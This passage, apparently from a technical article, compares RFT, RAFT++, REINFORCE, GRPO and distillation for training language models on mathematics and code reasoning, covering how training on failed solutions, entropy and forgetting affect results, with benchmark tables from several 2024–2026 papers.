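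Developers can also give wrong answers a reward of −1, which pushes their probability down. GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, goes a step further and compares each completion with the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share m of the group is correct, each right answer gets a weight of √((1 − m)/m) and each wrong one gets −√(m/(1 − m)). For eight completions, the weights are:

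| Correct out of 8 | RFT, right and wrong | REINFORCE with ±1, right and wrong | GRPO, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, 0 | none, −1 | none, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 2.65, −0.38 |
| 5 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 0.77, −1.29 |
| 8 | 1, none | 1, none | 0, none |

GRPO gives the only correct completion on a hard prompt more than three times the weight of each correct completion in the bakery problem, where five of eight were correct. It gets no training signal from a prompt whose completions are all correct or all wrong.

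### RAFT against GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much the incorrect solutions contribute to training. In each iteration, the current model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 mathematics problems, and RAFT trained it only on the correct ones. The table shows average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Trains on failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
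|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE with ±1 | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ closes most of the gap between RAFT and GRPO without training on any incorrect answers. It corrects for changes in the model after a batch is sampled. It multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled, and stops updating the token once that ratio rises past a limit. The limit keeps the model from continually raising the probability of the same text. Both parts seem necessary, since using the ratio without the limit did worse than plain RAFT.

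RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, its entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens, fell much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues think RAFT++ slowed because the model had stopped trying different lines of reasoning. When they trained the Llama model with a looser upper limit, entropy stayed higher and the later stages of training improved. This supports their explanation, but it also means that training on failures isn't the only way to keep a model exploring.

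In tests of what gives GRPO its advantage over REINFORCE, removing prompts with only wrong answers gave the largest improvement, while dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. Reinforce-Rej, which drops prompts with all wrong or all right answers, matched GRPO. RFT skips all-wrong prompts automatically. This may be why RAFT beat REINFORCE on the weaker Llama model, which would have had more such prompts.

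### Why penalising failures can preserve variety

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two parts of RL separately. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to make its correct solutions to MATH problems more likely, and another to make its wrong solutions less likely. Both copies generated new samples throughout training. The copy trained on correct solutions improved at pass@1 but did worse than the original model when given more than eight attempts. The copy trained on wrong solutions matched or beat the original model at every number of attempts up to 256, and its entropy stayed close to the original model's.

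Correct solutions alone did not improve Qwen3-4B, which the researchers ran without its long "thinking" mode. Wrong solutions alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9%.

Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones have the same objective, because the pass rate and the failure rate add up to one. Suppose the next token is A with probability 60%, B with 30% or C with 10%, and that A and B lead to right answers while C leads to a wrong one. Rewarding one draw of A changes the three tokens' scores in proportion to +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, so B's score falls although B is just as correct. Penalising one draw of C changes them in proportion to +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9, which raises both A and B. Over many draws, however, the average change per draw is the same for both methods, at +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09.

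The difference that Zhu and colleagues found must therefore come from how training approximates the objective, using a handful of samples per prompt and several updates on each batch. Training raises the probability of whichever correct solutions the model happens to sample and lowers the probability of other correct ones, so the sampled solutions become more likely to appear in the next batch too. The same drift removes solutions from small RFT datasets. Positive-only training is noisiest on prompts the model usually solves, because nearly all the samples are correct.

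On prompts the model usually fails, the penalties are noisy. That could reconcile Zhu and colleagues' result with Xiong and colleagues' finding that prompts do harm when every sampled answer is wrong. Xiong and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model, four samples per prompt and a problem set that included olympiad questions. Zhu and colleagues used stronger models, eight samples per prompt and the easier MATH problems, so they probably had far fewer prompts with no correct samples.

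### Finding the useful part of a failure

A failed solution often has several sound steps before the mistake, and penalising the whole solution discourages those steps too. To locate the mistake, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, cut each wrong solution after every step and had the model finish it several times from there. They took the mistake to be the step after which the model was least likely to reach the right answer. They then cut the wrong solution off at that step and trained the model to prefer a correct solution over it.

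The models were DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama 2 7B, first trained on solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding RFT on the models' own correct solutions helped as much as doubling the number of GPT-4 and Gemini solutions, and adding the step-level comparisons helped as much as using eight times as many. Training on arbitrary pairs of right and wrong solutions didn't improve on the starting model.

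Errors fall much more slowly than the amount of data grows. The fitted error rate is proportional to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the amount of data. Eight times the data therefore removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. Twice the data removes about 10% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, the distillation recipe mentioned earlier, requires neither penalties nor repeated completions. It leaves the steps that the critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, marks as harmful out of the loss but keeps them in the student's context, so the student can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, tested on SWE-bench Verified.

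| Training runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful (RFT) | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, harmful steps masked in the failed runs | 32.2% |

Compared with training on everything, discarding the failed runs (RFT) gained 2.4 points and masking their bad steps gained 3.7. The masked dataset was twice the size of the RFT dataset, so part of masking's 1.3-point lead may come from having more data. A cleaner comparison used only the failed runs, and there masking raised the score from 28.5% to 29.7% over several training runs.

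On 444 human-labelled steps, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones, and only 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. Also masking the steps it flagged in successful runs lowered the score to 29.4%, so masking seems to help only where harmful steps are common enough to outweigh the critic's mistakes.

### How much training changes the rest of the model

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Training with GRPO improved accuracy on the new tasks with almost no loss on the benchmarks, while SFT reached similar accuracy only with large losses. For mathematics and science, the SFT data was one correct answer per prompt from DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o.

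To find out whether the failures or the authorship mattered, they compared four methods on the science questions:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Written by other models | SFT | SimPO, which contrasts right and wrong answers |

Models trained with either method in the top row forgot little, and much less than those trained with either method in the bottom row. The top-left method, RFT with fresh samples, trains only on correct outputs, so a model doesn't need to train on its failures to keep its other abilities.

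Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task alone, predicted forgetting fairly well in the language models (R² = 0.71) and very well in a small image classifier (0.96). They describe rejection sampling as a projection, meaning the shortest move from the model's distribution p to one that is always correct. As noted earlier, that move ends at p+. For any always-correct distribution q,

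KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p+) − log s,

so the shortest distance is −log s. That is 0.11 at a pass rate of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 3.0 at 0.05.

These distances are for the whole completion. A teacher's text is usually much further away, because the student has to learn the teacher's wording along with its reasoning. If that wording adds 0.1 per token to the student's loss, it adds 50 to the total loss on a 500-token solution.

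The same formula shows why a model's own text can limit what it learns. Knowing that a completion is correct gives one bit of information at a pass rate of 0.5 and almost none at a pass rate near 1. At a pass rate of zero, there is no correct completion to train on. By contrast, a teacher's solution can contain a fact or technique that the student has never used.

The image classifier experiment directly tests p+. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as a correct label. Training on arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit, made the model forget how to recognise clothing. Training on the correct labels whose distribution was closest to the model's original predictions caused less forgetting than RL did. The projection result implies that those labels follow p+, the distribution RFT samples from.

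Language models don't always benefit in the same way. Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game called Countdown, then measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks, including two safety tests. The table compares GRPO with SFT on correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B.

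| Model and new task | Gain, teacher's text | Loss elsewhere, teacher's text | Gain, GRPO | Loss elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

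They also tried a single round of RFT, sampling from the original model, keeping the correct answers and training on them for two passes. The model forgot far more than it did with GRPO, for a similar gain. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy, even with more passes.

Overfitting would explain why RFT forgot so much here and so little in *RL's Razor*. Memorising one sample from p+ changes a model much more than moving to p+ does. If a model's log-probability averages −0.3 per token, a 500-token solution totals −150, and learning to repeat it exactly means raising that total to zero. A digit label is a single choice among ten, so the classifier had much less to memorise.

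When Chen and colleagues had the Qwen models generate a new dataset before each pass, there was little or no forgetting, and accuracy matched or beat SFT on the teacher's text. KL divergence from the original model didn't always predict forgetting in their experiments, so distance may be only part of the explanation.

### Own solutions or a teacher's?

Forgetting aside, a model may learn a task better from its own text than from a stronger model's. When Setlur and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-7B on one correct solution per problem, it scored more than a percentage point higher with its own solutions than with those by GPT-4 and Gemini. The original model assigned its own solutions a higher probability, and the researchers think this made it less likely to memorise them. But those solutions came from a version already trained on GPT-4 and Gemini solutions, so they probably reflected some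 of what it had learned from those two models.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, report a larger gap. To make a reasoning model write less, they trained it on 1,000 of its own solutions, many of them shortened. It scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, compared with 43.3% and 26.7% when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions. Keeping only the 421 correct solutions also lowered the scores, to 43.3% and 33.3%, though that cut the dataset by more than half.

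These gaps are weak evidence because each test has 30 problems and the scores seem to come from one attempt at each. In the main results, which average 16 attempts, what seems to be the same model scored 59.4% and 32.7%. Training on 1,000 solutions from an outside source, a baseline in the main results, lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 59.3% to 51.4% but raised that of three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 2.7 to 5.6 points. Those three models had already learned to write like DeepSeek-R1, so the outside solutions may have suited them better.

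*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared RL on a model's own attempts with SFT on a teacher's correct ones. The student was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both methods used the same easy, machine-written physics problems.

| Test problems | Original | RL | SFT on teacher's solutions |
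|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, easy | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Machine-written, medium | 26.7% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Adapted from research papers | 19.1% | 25.0% | 19.5% |
| Adapted from textbooks and lecture notes | 8.8% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| TPBench (theoretical physics) | 25.7% | 31.4% | 29.0% |

SFT did better on problems like those in training, and RL did better on the rest. The two models also reasoned differently. The original model corrected itself about 24 times per solution, for example by writing that it had made a mistake. RL left that average unchanged, while SFT lowered it to 14 and made the solutions 17% longer. After RL, the model corrected itself more often in right solutions (20.6 times, up from 12.9) and less often in wrong ones. Woodward and colleagues suggest that RL shifted self-correction to where it helps. But the RL model also solved harder problems, which would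 need more corrections anyway.

The experiment didn't include an RFT model, so it can't show whether RL generalised better because the student wrote its own training text, because it learned from failures, or because it kept drawing new samples.

### When each approach does better

Distillation has the clearest advantage when the student lacks an entire style of reasoning. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) argues that SFT on a large model's reasoning can give smaller models strong reasoning without RL. Even the teacher's wrong solutions can provide much of this benefit. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter base model trained on 19,000 wrong solutions by DeepSeek-R1 scored about 42% on AIME 2024, compared with 10% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Training on correct solutions was only 5 to 10 points better. The student seems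 to have learned mainly to reason at length and check its work, which it could not have learned from its own short solutions.

The strongest teacher doesn't necessarily produce the best student. Of the three teachers that Woodward and colleagues tried, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved the fewest problems but produced the best student, which scored 58.4% on the easy problems. The two larger teachers, whose solutions were much shorter or longer than the student's own, produced students that scored 50.4% and 47.3%. Mixing all three sources gave 50.4%. *TraceForge* (2026) proposes keeping a strong teacher's answer but generating the reasoning in the style of the student's own model family.

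A model's own solutions become more attractive once it can solve a fair share of the problems, especially if it must keep its other abilities. Varied sampling can make them more useful still, as in Gurung and colleagues' comparison with a 235-billion-parameter teacher. RFT suits short training runs and verifiers that reject many correct answers. Developers with enough compute to keep sampling have more reason to choose RL, particularly for long runs in which positive-only training would stop exploring. But RL can also reduce variety. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO lowered entropy and did worse than the untrained model at 256 attempts.
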